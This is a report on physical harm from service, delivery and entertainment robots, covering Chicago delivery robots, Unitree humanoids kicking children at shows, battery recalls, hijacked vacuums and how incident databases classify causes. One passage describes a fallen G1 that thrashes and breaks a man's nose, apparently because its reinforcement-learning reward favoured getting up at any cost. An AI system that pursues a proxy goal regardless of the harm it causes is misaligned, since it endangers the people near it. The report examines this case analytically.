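| May 2026 | 4,300 | 1,000 |

In November 2025 the most common theme was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. Robertson said those affected included people using wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. Other entries described collisions or interference with emergency vehicles. One signatory needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot and hit its flag.

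The thousand entries do not all describe separate incidents. The campaign says some people used the field to express worries about surveillance, and several people may have reported the same blocked pavement. People who sign a petition against robots are also more likely than their neighbours to notice and report trouble. Bill Conway, an alderman whose ward was an early testing ground, told Axios in December 2025 that he had received only "a handful of questions" about the robots.

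Other incidents go unreported. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes someone who said that reporting took "a lot of effort" and that many people wouldn't do it. A person delayed by a robot for a minute has little reason to take ten minutes to fill out a form. The complaints can therefore show that robots block people, how they do it and where to look for it, but not how often it happens per delivery. To estimate that rate, the city would need the number of trips and a sample of the robots' video, including video from trips that drew no complaint.

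The companies' permits require them to report injuries, and two city departments review monthly reports from each company, according to CBS News and WBEZ Chicago. An injury report wouldn't cover a robot that kept someone in the road without touching her. In December 2025 the city added a category for delivery robots to 311, its service for non-emergency requests and complaints. These complaints are also self-reported, but they go straight to the city, and people can make them without opposing the trial. The press coverage doesn't include a total for these complaints.

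On 31 August 2026 a runner filmed several Coco robots clustered on a Chicago pavement, obstructing it. The company said a deployment error had made them all reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco apologised but didn't say whether a person or the software had made the error.

The main restriction has come from one alderman, Daniel La Spata, who refused to let either company expand in the 1st Ward after 83.7% of respondents to a survey strongly disagreed with expansion. The 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) says that Coco could keep its limited area east of Wood Street, although several outlets called the decision a ban. The survey's hundreds of respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the result reflects the views of people who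 cared enough to answer.

After the shelter crashes, Mayor Brandon Johnson said that the trial was meant to evaluate performance and identify what needed improving, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. Serve Robotics has since extended its deliveries to three more neighbourhoods with over 48,000 residents, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reported in December. The trial ends after May 2027 unless the council votes to continue it.

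## Humanoid performers that hit spectators

Humanoid robots dance and do martial arts in Chinese shopping centres, parks and museums, often with small children at the front of the crowd. Accounts of such shows between November 2025 and June 2026 describe injuries to six people, four of them children. In most cases the robot was, or appeared to be, a model from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. Its G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, starts at about $13,500 and has 23 degrees of freedom (roughly, 23 motorised joints), according to NDTV (2026).

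Unlike delivery robots, which plan their movements as they go, performing robots mostly repeat movements that somebody chose in advance. The cause of an injury therefore depends largely on who started the movement and whether anything could have stopped it.

### The girl who lost four teeth in Xiangyang

The most serious injury happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, where a five-year-old girl had come with her kindergarten class to see a robot perform. Her mother, surnamed Wang, watched the museum's camera footage several times and described it in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). A staff member steered the robot closer to the children standing around it. The robot then took two steps forward and spun with one leg raised, kicking the girl, who had not moved. The kick split her upper lip, knocked out one tooth and loosened another, which later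 fell out. Two more baby teeth came out during treatment because the blow had damaged her gum. She needed three stitches and has had five laser sessions for the scar.

The museum blamed the operator, an employee of Hefei Anda Exhibition Technology, which runs the site. A museum official said he "did not properly judge the safe distance" and misoperated the robot, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). The official also said the robot was still in training and rehearsal and was not part of the planned visit, but Wang said watching it was the theme of the kindergarten trip.

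By the museum's account, this was human error, because a person steered the robot towards the children and triggered the kick. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, instead attributes the harm to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". Neither the museum's account nor the family's supports that.

The family asked for the operator's qualifications, his training records and the robot's operating log, but received none. The log could show whether he pressed the wrong button or pressed the right one too close to the children.

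The company offered 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) on top of medical costs, while the family wanted 150,000. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported that the two sides had settled for an undisclosed sum by 27 August 2026. The museum opened its humanoid exhibit to the public a month after the accident, and the shows were still running in August.

### How a robot performs a kick

A kick begins as a reference motion, which is a timed list of positions for every joint. An animator can design the motion, or a person can perform it for motion-capture cameras and software can adapt the recording to the robot's proportions. With 23 joints and 50 sets of positions a second, a one-minute routine is a table of 69,000 numbers. Such robots commonly work this way, though Unitree's software may differ. The numbers in these examples are invented unless a source is given.

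If the robot played the table back directly, it would soon fall over, because a real floor is never quite as flat or as grippy as the designer assumed. A controller therefore adjusts the movements to keep the robot upright. Engineers often train the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot attempts the routine many thousands of times, gaining points for staying close to the reference motion and losing them for falling. The simulation also pushes the robot at random so that the controller learns to recover.

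On the real robot, the controller receives the joint angles, the tilt and rotation of the body, and the next line of the table. It sets a target angle for each joint, and the motor pushes towards it:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

None of these inputs contains information about the audience. Even a robot with a camera will not adjust its dance to spectators if its controller doesn't receive the images.

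The controller registers contact with a person only as a joint in the wrong position. Suppose a kicking leg hits a child and stops 0.3 radians (17 degrees) short of its target. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, the hip motor applies a torque of 30 newton-metres. If the routine then moves the target so that the gap doubles, the torque doubles too. The controller works against the child's body as it would against a shove or an uneven floor. Good balance is therefore not evidence that a robot can detect a child, and it may help the robot stay upright and finish the kick.

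Software could treat a sudden rise in torque as a collision and stop the robot. But torque also jumps when the robot lands after a spin, so the threshold has to be high enough to ignore normal landings, and a kick would exceed it only after the foot had hit someone.

The operator walks the robot around with a remote control and presses a button to start a move or a whole routine. A former robot rental worker told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that fast learners can pick this up in an hour or two.

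Some systems take the reference motion from a live performer instead of a table. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while mimicking him. Such a system can copy a man's kick accurately without detecting that he is standing in front of the robot.

### Routines that carry on after a blow

On 21 March 2026 a dancing robot hit a young boy in the face at a show in Shaanxi province. NDTV presumes, without confirmation, that the robot was a G1. It approached the audience swinging its arms and struck the boy as it spun around, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026). He clutched his mouth and cried. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported that staff tried to hold the robot, but it kept dancing for more than ten seconds before they shut it off. Social media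 users complained that the staff had gone to the robot before the boy. The press accounts include no statement from the organiser and no details of any medical treatment.

The reports also differ on the barrier. NDTV describes a cordoned-off area, World Journal says there was no safety railing, and CafeMom (2026) mentions a barricade that "doesn't look very sturdy". All three could be describing the same flimsy cordon.

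Liberty Times and World Journal suggest that the arm had lost precise control. It is at least as likely that the arm moved correctly but the robot was in the wrong place. Many controllers follow joint angles and don't track the robot's position on the floor, so a robot can drift without losing its balance. If each of 100 steps takes it one centimetre further forward than planned, it ends up a metre closer to the crowd. If it faces ten degrees off course and walks three metres, it ends up half a metre to one side.

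The same thing may have happened in Chengdu in February. A robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising, according to China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). World Journal reported that the robot kicked the spectator and also fell over. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) calls this a malfunction but doesn't identify a failed part.

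Another AI-generated summary, OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), claims that the robot "failed to detect the child". That would be a detection error only if the software was checking for people. The robot's behaviour fits a lack of sensing better, because it carried on after hitting the boy, even while staff were trying to hold it. Nobody has published evidence that the dance used obstacle detection.

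In a similar accident the same month, a humanoid robot's leg hit a boy during a martial-arts sequence at a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province. The robot was one of four performing on a stage. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly asked people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch the robots. Yicai quotes someone from the rental company as saying that a robot can't stop its performance in time once it has received the instruction.

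A two-legged robot is hard to stop safely partway through a movement. If the operator cuts the power while it is on one foot, the 35-kilogram robot may fall on people nearby. To stop safely, it has to put the raised foot down. If the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react and a kick lasts half a second, the kick is over before he can stop it, so he can prevent it only by not starting it.

### Was the Urumqi robot working "as intended"?

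On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a robot in a blue wig kicked a boy of about six at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. 星島頭條's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) identifies the robot as a G1, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) calls it only a likely G1.

The robot had been punching, kicking and moving forward. It then turned in a circle and kicked the boy, who doubled over, according to East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026). It took a few steps back, stood still for a few seconds and backed away again. Liberty Times reported that there was no cordon and nobody was keeping order.

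A parent said the boy was fine, but that the park's manager had been operating the robot and staff did nothing to help. Another parent supplied video evidence, according to the Hong Kong site HK01. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) also reports the mother's complaint that staff were "slow to react".

The park posted a video of the robot wearing a sign that said it was sorry and blamed its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng. Chinese state media reported that the park had paused the performance, but the same post advertised martial-arts shows all day, so any pause may have been brief. When reporters from the newspaper Dahe Daily called, the park hung up.

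The claim that the robot was working "as intended" has no traceable source. The subheading of Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, attributes it to unnamed engineers, but the article itself is written to be funny and doesn't mention any engineers.

The claim could still be true of the machinery. The robot completed its turn, kicked and stayed upright, which suggests that its joints and controller were working. But the video can't show whether anyone meant the robot to travel so far forward, and the park presumably didn't intend it to kick a child, even if the kick itself was planned.

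The video does not support the claim, made in a popular Reddit caption, that the robot "goes rogue". The robot retreated because the manager was backing it away by remote control, though some viewers might take the movement for remorse.

According to the AI Incident Database, the exact cause was not established. If the manager steered the robot up to the children and pressed the button for a spinning kick, the cause was human error, as in Xiangyang. If he started a long routine while everyone was out of range, and the gap between them and the robot then closed, the cause was scripted motion.

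The boy was fortunate. Prada cites more than 100 newton-metres of torque for the G1's joints. At the end of a 0.6-metre leg, 100 newton-metres gives a steady push of about 167 newtons, roughly the weight of 17 kilograms. The momentum of the swinging leg adds to that.

### When balance control does the harm

In the Shaanxi and Urumqi cases, the robot hit someone with a movement from its show. In a video that circulated in February 2026, a G1 performing for a crowd in China instead lost its balance, thrashed its limbs on the ground and hit a man in the nose. He appeared to be its operator rather than a spectator, according to Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*.

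Futurism writes that he was trying to stop the robot from tipping over, while Origo's Hungarian report, *Ha másnak nem, akkor verőlegénynek beválhatnak a robotok* (2026), says he rushed over to pick it up after it fell. His nose bled heavily and may have been broken. Neither account includes a response from an organiser or mentions barriers, which would not have protected someone handling the robot anyway.

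Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for the robotics company Booster Robotics, blamed the robot's training. He said the robot had learned to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. Reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour if the score depends only on getting up, because wild kicking then doesn't lower the score. Such a score would be a poor proxy for what the owner wants, which includes not being kicked.

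Chen's explanation is plausible, but Unitree hasn't confirmed it, and Chen may work for a competitor. Futurism adds that fallen G1s often thrash. Origo calls the injury human error because the man went too close. Going too close was a mistake, but he didn't command the kick. If Chen is right, the main cause was a lack of sensing, and the proxy goal contributed.

#### The H1 on a safety cable

Another Unitree humanoid, the H1, thrashed at a demonstration in 2025 while attached to a safety cable. DCNews, a Romanian site, dates the event to two years before its October 2026 article. Many viewers thought the robot was trying to escape. According to DCNews, the developers said the cable, fixed near the robot's head, had disturbed balance software designed for a body that can move freely.

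The controller expects forces from gravity, the floor and the robot's own motors. It has no term for a cable, so a small pull can start a loop:

1. The robot sways forward, and the cable tightens and pulls its head back.
2. The tilt sensor registers a backward rotation, which on a free body would mean the start of a fall.
3. The controller throws the torso forward to prevent the fall.
4. The torso pulls against the cable, which jerks it back harder than before.
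5. The sensor registers a larger rotation, and the controller makes a larger correction.

The loop dies out only if each new tilt is smaller than the last. A one-degree sway soon disappears if each tilt is half as large as the one before, but it grows to more than eleven degrees in six rounds if each is one and a half times as large. At five rounds a second, that takes little more than a second.

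The developers could have switched off the balance controller while the robot was on the cable, or trained it with a cable attached. A camera pointed at the audience would not have helped. Of these humanoid cases, this one comes closest to a misread situation, because the software responded to a tug as if it were a fall. But that explanation comes from the developers. DCNews mentions no injury or damage, so the event doesn't qualify as an incident.

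Grabbing a robot may have a similar effect, because a person's arms also apply forces that the controller doesn't expect. That could have contributed to the nose injury. It also makes holding a dancing robot risky, but people often have no quicker way to stop one. Zwiezen reports that in March 2026 three employees of a hot-pot restaurant in California had to restrain a dancing robot waiter that would not stop.

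### Fright and an unwanted hug

Police in Macau took away a Unitree robot in March 2026 after it frightened an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment, NDTV reported. The fright harmed her, but this is a borderline case because NDTV doesn't describe any contact and the robot may not have made a wrong movement. A force limit would have made no difference. Keeping the robot away from people who hadn't chosen to watch it might have helped.

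At a university sports event in Xi'an, a dancing humanoid robot unexpectedly hugged a student without injuring her. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes the hug to interference from drone signals. Interference might have triggered the wrong move, but so might an operator's mistake. The robot could also have been performing a scripted arm movement that closed its arms around her because she was in the way.

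### Distance, barriers and rules

The five shows in which a robot hit a spectator had weak barriers or none:

| Place and date | Barrier | Person hit |
|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, 12 November 2025 | None, according to the family | Girl, 5 |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | None | Elderly spectator |
| Shaanxi, 21 March 2026 | Disputed, at most a light one | Young boy |
| Linyi, March 2026 | Cordon that children crossed | Boy |
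| Urumqi, 1 June 2026 | None | Boy, about 6 |

None of the accounts gives the distance in metres, but an operator could easily misjudge it. Suppose a robot's kick reaches 0.7 metres from its body, its routine takes it one metre towards the crowd, drift adds another metre, and a child leans or steps half a metre forward. The front row should then be at least 3.2 metres from the robot's starting point, but an operator who considers only the leg's length might allow one metre.

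Keeping spectators at a distance also requires a barrier. A child running at two metres per second covers a metre in the half-second that a kick takes. A rigid fence can hold back both the child and a robot that has drifted, but tape can hold back neither. Some stunts need even more room because a loose part can fly further than a robot can kick. On 22 October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

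China had no common standard for viewing distances at robot shows or for operator training in August 2026, according to China Newsweek. Robot operators there don't need a licence, unlike drone pilots. An amusement park operations manager, under the pseudonym Huang Nan, told the magazine that precautions depend entirely on self-discipline. His park has four regular operators, assigns a safety officer to every show and clears the crowd before the robots make large movements. The market research firm iiMedia expected the robot rental market to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026, so many operators are probably new to the work.

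Zhou Di, an engineer on the science ministry's panel of experts, told Yicai that organisers shouldn't rely on robots to recognise danger, because crowds easily block their sensors and children move suddenly. He called for rigid barriers to keep spectators away from kicks and arm swings, compulsory limits on torque and range of movement, and stop buttons within easy reach. He said that at many shows, organisers don't reduce the robot's force or range of movement because they want to impress the audience.

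Responsibility is also hard to settle. Luo Sikai, a lawyer, told Yicai that the company operating the robot is directly liable for an operator's mistake, while the manufacturer is liable only if there is evidence of a defect. Robot accidents usually have no equivalent of the police report that assigns responsibility after a car crash, so families such as the one in Xiangyang are left to negotiate or sue.

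The closest thing to a new rule is a pilot scheme in Beijing's economic development zone. Media reports cited by Yicai call it China's first "sandbox" approval process for commercial robot performances. Organisers must have a safety officer on site and an electronic fence that keeps the robot inside its performance area. A reliable fence could have stopped the robots in Shaanxi and Chengdu from moving into the crowd, but it would not have protected the boy in Linyi, who had climbed into the robots' area.

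## Incidents caused by batteries, operators and intruders

Some robots cause harm for reasons unrelated to how well they interpret their surroundings. A pool cleaner can catch fire while charging in an empty garage, and a robot that is working properly can smash a pane of glass because somebody pressed the wrong button. Official recalls are the best record of failed parts, and the press is the main public source on operators' mistakes and intrusions.

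### How a battery fault becomes a fire

The Zodiac Freerider is a cordless robot that cleans swimming pools. According to *Product Recall* (2025), a notice on the British government's website, the plastic block that holds the battery didn't cool for long enough on the assembly line after moulding, which weakened it. Screwing the battery into the block could then crack the casing and let in water. Water in a lithium battery can cause a short circuit and set off thermal runaway, in which the battery keeps heating itself until it burns.

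A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with a thin plastic film between them, soaked in a flammable liquid. In a short circuit, current runs straight from one electrode to the other and heats the cell. Once the cell is hot enough, the chemicals inside it react and give off more heat. These reactions speed up steeply as the temperature rises, roughly doubling every ten degrees, but the heat that escapes grows only in proportion to the difference from the surrounding air. With invented numbers, a single cell in a garage at 20°C might behave like this:

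| Cell temperature | Heat produced | Heat lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 1 watt | 4 watts | Cools |
| 80°C | 4 watts | 6 watts | Cools |
| 90°C | 8 watts | 7 watts | Heats up |
| 100°C | 16 watts | 8 watts | Heats up faster |

Just below 90°C, this cell starts producing heat faster than it loses it, and after that unplugging the charger doesn't help. The film between the electrodes melts, the electrodes touch over a larger area, and the liquid turns to gas, which bursts out and can ignite. One burning cell can then heat its neighbours past the same temperature.

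Researchers at FSRI, an American fire-research institute, heated five cells in a battery pack of the type that powers e-bikes and scooters. Thermal runaway began after about 45 minutes and spread through the whole pack, with flames reaching three to four feet. A small robot's battery may hold less energy, but robots often charge unattended, so nobody may notice the first smoke.

### Recalls of mowers and pool cleaners

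Most of the American recalls involve electrical defects. Husqvarna's all-wheel-drive mowers had batteries that could overheat, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022). Moisture could short-circuit the circuit board in the charging stations of STIHL's iMOW mowers (CPSC, *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers*, 2023). Two Wybotics pool cleaners overheated or caught fire both on and off the charger (CPSC, *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards*, 2026).

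Aiper recalled both a robotic pool cleaner and the model it offered as a replacement. In August 2023 it recalled the Elite Pro because the battery could overheat if an owner plugged in the cord without its adapter (CPSC, *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled*). Owners could exchange it for a Seagull Pro, which Aiper later recalled because its adapter could overheat (CPSC, *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled*, 2025).

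CPSC (2008) describes a much older recall of LawnBott mowers whose blades kept turning when someone lifted the machine. A foot could also reach the blades through a gap at the side. No part had broken, so the problem was a missing safeguard rather than a hardware fault.

| Product | Year of recall | Units in the US | Reports | Reports per 1,000 units | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawnBott mowers | 2008 | 530 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 minor cut |
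| Husqvarna mowers | 2022 | 1,400 | 5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| STIHL charging stations | 2023 | 2,700 | 8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Aiper Elite Pro | 2023 | 22,000 | 17 | 0.8 | 1 minor burn |
| Aiper Seagull Pro | 2025 | 32,660 | 19 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wybotics pool cleaners | 2026 | 5,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 |

Together these recalls cover about 64,000 units and 60 reports. The two injuries were minor, but the Seagull Pro and the Wybotics robots damaged property in a total of 14 incidents. These figures cover only models with a known defect, so they don't show how often home robots in general overheat.

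Battery defects also occur in products that aren't robots. In July 2026 Rowenta recalled about 3,660 hand-held cordless vacuums because their batteries could ignite. According to CPSC's *Vacuum Cleaners*, the company had received two reports of batteries overheating or failing to charge, plus 65 more worldwide.

#### When software damages the battery

The Husqvarna case shows that software can cause a hardware fault. *Product Recall* (2022), a British notice about the same mowers, reports that the way they charged strained the batteries and wore them out unusually fast. Product Safety Australia adds that the worn batteries could short-circuit, overheat or ignite. Husqvarna's main remedy was a software update, though American owners also received a new battery if theirs had gone through more than 1,200 charging cycles.

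This still counts as a hardware fault under the four questions because the battery failed. The charging software was an earlier cause, but its error didn't involve sensing the mower's surroundings, so a better camera would not have prevented the failure.

The official counts of fires also differ. The American notice lists five reports of overheating, including two fires, while the British notice lists five fires. The British figure may include incidents in other countries or count all five cases of overheating as fires.

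#### A stuck sensor that looks like a misreading

Honda recalled several of its Miimo mowers in Europe in July 2024. According to *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower*, a notice from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards, repeated contact with obstacles could cause the shaft that holds a sensor to stick, and the mower could then fail to detect obstacles. Certifico, which reproduces European safety alerts, describes the part as a combined collision and lift sensor, so the same fault could disable both obstacle detection and the blade cut-off.

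Neither notice gives the number of mowers or injuries. The serial-number ranges in the British notice contain about 16,500 numbers, so that notice covers at most that many mowers. The HRM 3000, which damaged many hedgehog carcasses in the Danish tests, isn't on the list, so this defect probably doesn't explain those results.

A mower could drive into a child because its sensor was stuck, because it had no way to detect a child, or because its software misinterpreted the contact. The collision would look the same in each case, and only an inspection of the sensor could tell these causes apart. The cause of the Tallinn crash is similarly unclear, and a failed light sensor remains possible. The H1 on its safety cable, by contrast, looked broken although its parts apparently worked.

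### The Kiwibot fire in Berkeley

In December 2018, a food delivery robot caught fire outside the student union at the University of California, Berkeley. The robot, a knee-high Kiwibot made by Kiwi Campus, was idling when a battery began to smoulder, according to Masunaga's *Food delivery robot bursts into flames at UC Berkeley*. A bystander put out the flames with an extinguisher, and firefighters then sprayed the robot with foam in case it reignited. The Spoon's *Will its Delivery Robot Fire Burn Kiwi and Other Robot Startups* reports that nobody was hurt and that the fire caused no major property damage.

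The company suspended its service and blamed "human error when replacing the batteries". Someone had removed a working battery and installed a defective one, which went into thermal runaway. Reckoner, an Australian technology site, reports instead that the company failed to replace an old battery on schedule. Reckoner probably misread the company's blog post, which, as quoted in The Independent's *Kiwi delivery robot bursts in flames after ‘human error’ on Berkeley campus*, describes a completed swap.

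Kiwi also said the problem had affected less than 0.6% of its fleet. If only one robot was affected, the fleet had at least 167 robots.

#### Hardware fault or human error?

The robot would not have caught fire without both a defective battery and someone to swap it in. The installer's mistake was an earlier cause, but the case counts as a hardware fault under the four questions because the battery failed.

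The company's label isn't wrong, but it emphasizes one moment and leaves open why a defective battery was within a technician's reach, whether anyone had marked it, and whether the technician could have noticed the defect. Kiwi responded by introducing a review process for batteries and software to "rigorously monitor" each one, which suggests that the technician needed more help. NZ Herald reports that the robots used lithium-polymer batteries, a type also common in drones and e-scooters. Monitoring software can track a battery's voltage and temperature and shut off the charger or motors if either looks abnormal, but it can't stop thermal runaway once the cell is producing its own heat.

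An owner who plugged in the Aiper Elite Pro's cord without the adapter also made a mistake, and no part had to be defective beforehand, so human error fits this case better than the Kiwibot's. CPSC nevertheless treated the danger as a problem with the product, and Aiper replaced the robots. A plug that fits only the adapter would have prevented the mistake.

### The wrong button in Shenzhen

On 17 November 2016 a robot broke a glass booth at the China Hi-Tech Fair in Shenzhen, and the glass cut a visitor's leg. China Daily's *Robot attacks visitor during demonstration* (2016) reports that he went to hospital by ambulance and returned home after a few stitches. Sixth Tone (2016) reported that the cuts were on his ankles.

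The robot, called Xiaopang ("Little Chubby") in some reports and Fabo in others, was designed to educate and entertain children. What's on Weibo's *Chinese Robot Smashes Booth and Injures Man at Shenzhen Hi-Tech Fair* (2016) reported that, for the first time in China, a robot had "attacked" and injured a person. But the organisers said the next day that an employee of the exhibitor had pressed "forward" instead of "reverse". China Daily's article opens with that explanation, although its headline describes the robot as attacking a visitor.

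The accounts conflict over who was near the controls. What's on Weibo reports that the staff had left the robot unsupervised for a while, which is hard to reconcile with an employee pressing a button. The accounts could both be true if the staff left briefly and returned before the accident. The organisers' statement is more specific, but they had a reason to reassure visitors about the fair.

Even with the wrong command, the robot shouldn't have reached the glass. Bonnington reported in the Daily Dot that its sensors normally kept it from hitting things, but that its control panel was open at the time. Perhaps opening the panel disabled the sensors, as a maintenance mode might. In that case, the cause was human error, and the missing safeguard was a speed limit that stayed on during maintenance. If the robot had been limited to walking pace or slower, the operator might have had time to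 correct the mistake.

The AI Incident Database instead classifies the event under "lack of capability or robustness", although its summary mentions the mistaken button press. The summary also describes the robot as reversing, the opposite of what the organisers described. Anyone counting incidents by the database's categories would therefore attribute this one to the robot's limitations.

### Strangers in control of Ecovacs vacuums

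Australia's ABC News reported in October 2024 that intruders had taken over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American cities that May. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like a broken-up radio signal from his vacuum and saw in the app that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot. It soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his teenage son.

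On the same day, somebody took control of a robot vacuum in a Los Angeles home and chased the owner's dog with it. A few days later, another vacuum broadcast slurs at its owner in El Paso, Texas, until he unplugged it. ABC News could not determine how many robots the intruders controlled.

Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services in case people have reused them. The company said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems and promised owners a security update. Reused passwords may not be the full explanation, because a further check was supposed to protect the camera, and security researchers had already reported a weakness in that check.

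These cases count as human interference, since a person commanded each movement. It is less clear whether they all count as incidents, because the reports describe no physical injury or damage, and abuse from a loudspeaker doesn't depend on how a robot moves. The chase in Los Angeles comes closest to being one, because the robot's movement frightened or at least harassed an animal.

Researchers had warned about physical harm long before. A 2009 University of Washington study, described in *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018), tested the security of three household robots and identified ways a hacked one might hurt its owner or damage the home. *Robot Hazards* also argues that manufacturers often put no protection on the internal network that connects a robot's sensors and motors. The paper comes from a company that sells robot security and so has an interest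 in the warning. Its examples of injuries involve accidents rather than hackers.

An intruder who controls a robot's software may be able to override a speed limit or turn off obstacle detection. A bumper switch wired directly to the motors would still work, and a weak motor would still limit the robot's force. A vacuum's low weight probably limited what the intruders could do in 2024. Intruders controlling a mower or a 35-kilogram humanoid could do much more harm.

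### Why recalls and press reports are hard to compare

American law requires companies to tell CPSC about defects that could create a substantial risk of injury. British authorities that learn of an unsafe product, from their own investigations or from a business, must enter it in a national database. According to OPSS's *Product Recalls and Alerts*, the government publishes the entries for products that pose a serious or high risk or that companies have recalled. A battery defect can therefore become public even without video of a fire.

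The duty doesn't extend to owners. American recalls include only incidents reported to the company, so if an owner throws out a smoking pool cleaner without contacting anyone, the incident is left out. Recalls also mostly concern products that people buy. Kiwi could withdraw its own delivery robots without a consumer recall, so the fire in Berkeley is known from a blog post, social-media video and the press.

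The public usually learns of misreadings in the same way as it learned of the Kiwibot fire, so a collision is more likely to become known if it looks dramatic, happens in a busy place and has a victim willing to talk to reporters. Near misses on quiet streets go unreported. The company may fix the error with a software update, as Starship promised after the Tallinn crash, without publishing how many other robots made the same mistake.

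Raw totals could therefore rank the two problems in the wrong order. Suppose owners report one in three overheating batteries, while the press covers one in 50 collisions caused by misreading. Sixty reports of overheating would then represent 180 cases, but six news stories about collisions would represent 300. If the press covered one collision in five, the six stories would represent only 30. Nobody has measured either reporting rate, so the available figures can't show which problem is more common.

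The number of recalls also cannot be compared directly with the number of collisions in press coverage. A recall groups all the reports about one defect, so the American table contains 60 reports but only six recalls. The press usually treats each collision as a separate event, even if the robots involved ran the same software.

Recall figures are also published late. Wybotics stopped selling the second of its two models in November 2024, 17 months before the recall, whereas a video of a robot hitting someone can spread within a day. So a count of the past year's incidents will probably miss battery defects that are already causing fires.

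## How many incidents come from misreading

None of the main public records of robot harm sorts incidents involving home, service and entertainment robots by cause. Each record's entry rules also make incidents with some causes more likely to be included than others, so a count has to start from individual cases.

### What the records contain

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit archive of public documents about harm involving AI. On 16 November 2026, the newest entry on its front page was number 1828. The total number of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the total at more than 1,200 in 2025.

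The front page gives no figure for robots, but at least six entries involve robots of the kind covered here: the chess robot in Moscow, the delivery robot in Tempe, the incident at the Shenzhen fair, the kick in Urumqi, a delivery-robot crash in North Texas, and a Knightscope patrol robot that drove into a fountain in Washington without hurting anyone.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's entry rules. Editors check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm that followed, and adequate evidence. They test causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record allegations without ruling on them.

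A battery fire would usually fail that test. An incident with a robot that replays a fixed dance might also fail, because the guide defines AI by abilities such as perception, classification and prediction, although the editors did accept the Urumqi kick. Incidents are therefore more likely to be included if the robot's software interprets its surroundings, and only robots with such software can misread their surroundings.

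They also leave out most cases where a safeguard works. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm if a bystander cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

The number of entries doesn't measure how often incidents happen, because the database groups repeat cases with the same system, cause and harm as "variants" of the first one. Atherton (2026), reviewing the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, warns that clusters of entries can come from editors working through older reporting. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, writes that incidents with many press reports are typically more damaging, more sensational or both.

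The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a much larger record, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026. It also gives no total for robots. It is larger partly because it includes hazards, or events that could lead to harm. Recent entries include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

Software compiles the OECD's record of AI incidents from news articles. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models decide whether each event is an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and another model writes the title and summary from the top three articles. The OECD doesn't independently verify the results. The number of new entries is also unclear, because the same page gives an average of around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

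The Machine Record is a public register of incidents involving commercial robots. It numbers the Tallinn bus crash 0960, which suggests that it lists about 960 incidents, though the numbering may have gaps. It labels the crash by severity, type and company but not by cause. It grades its sources, and puts a post on the blogging platform note.com in the same tier as Estonia's public broadcaster.

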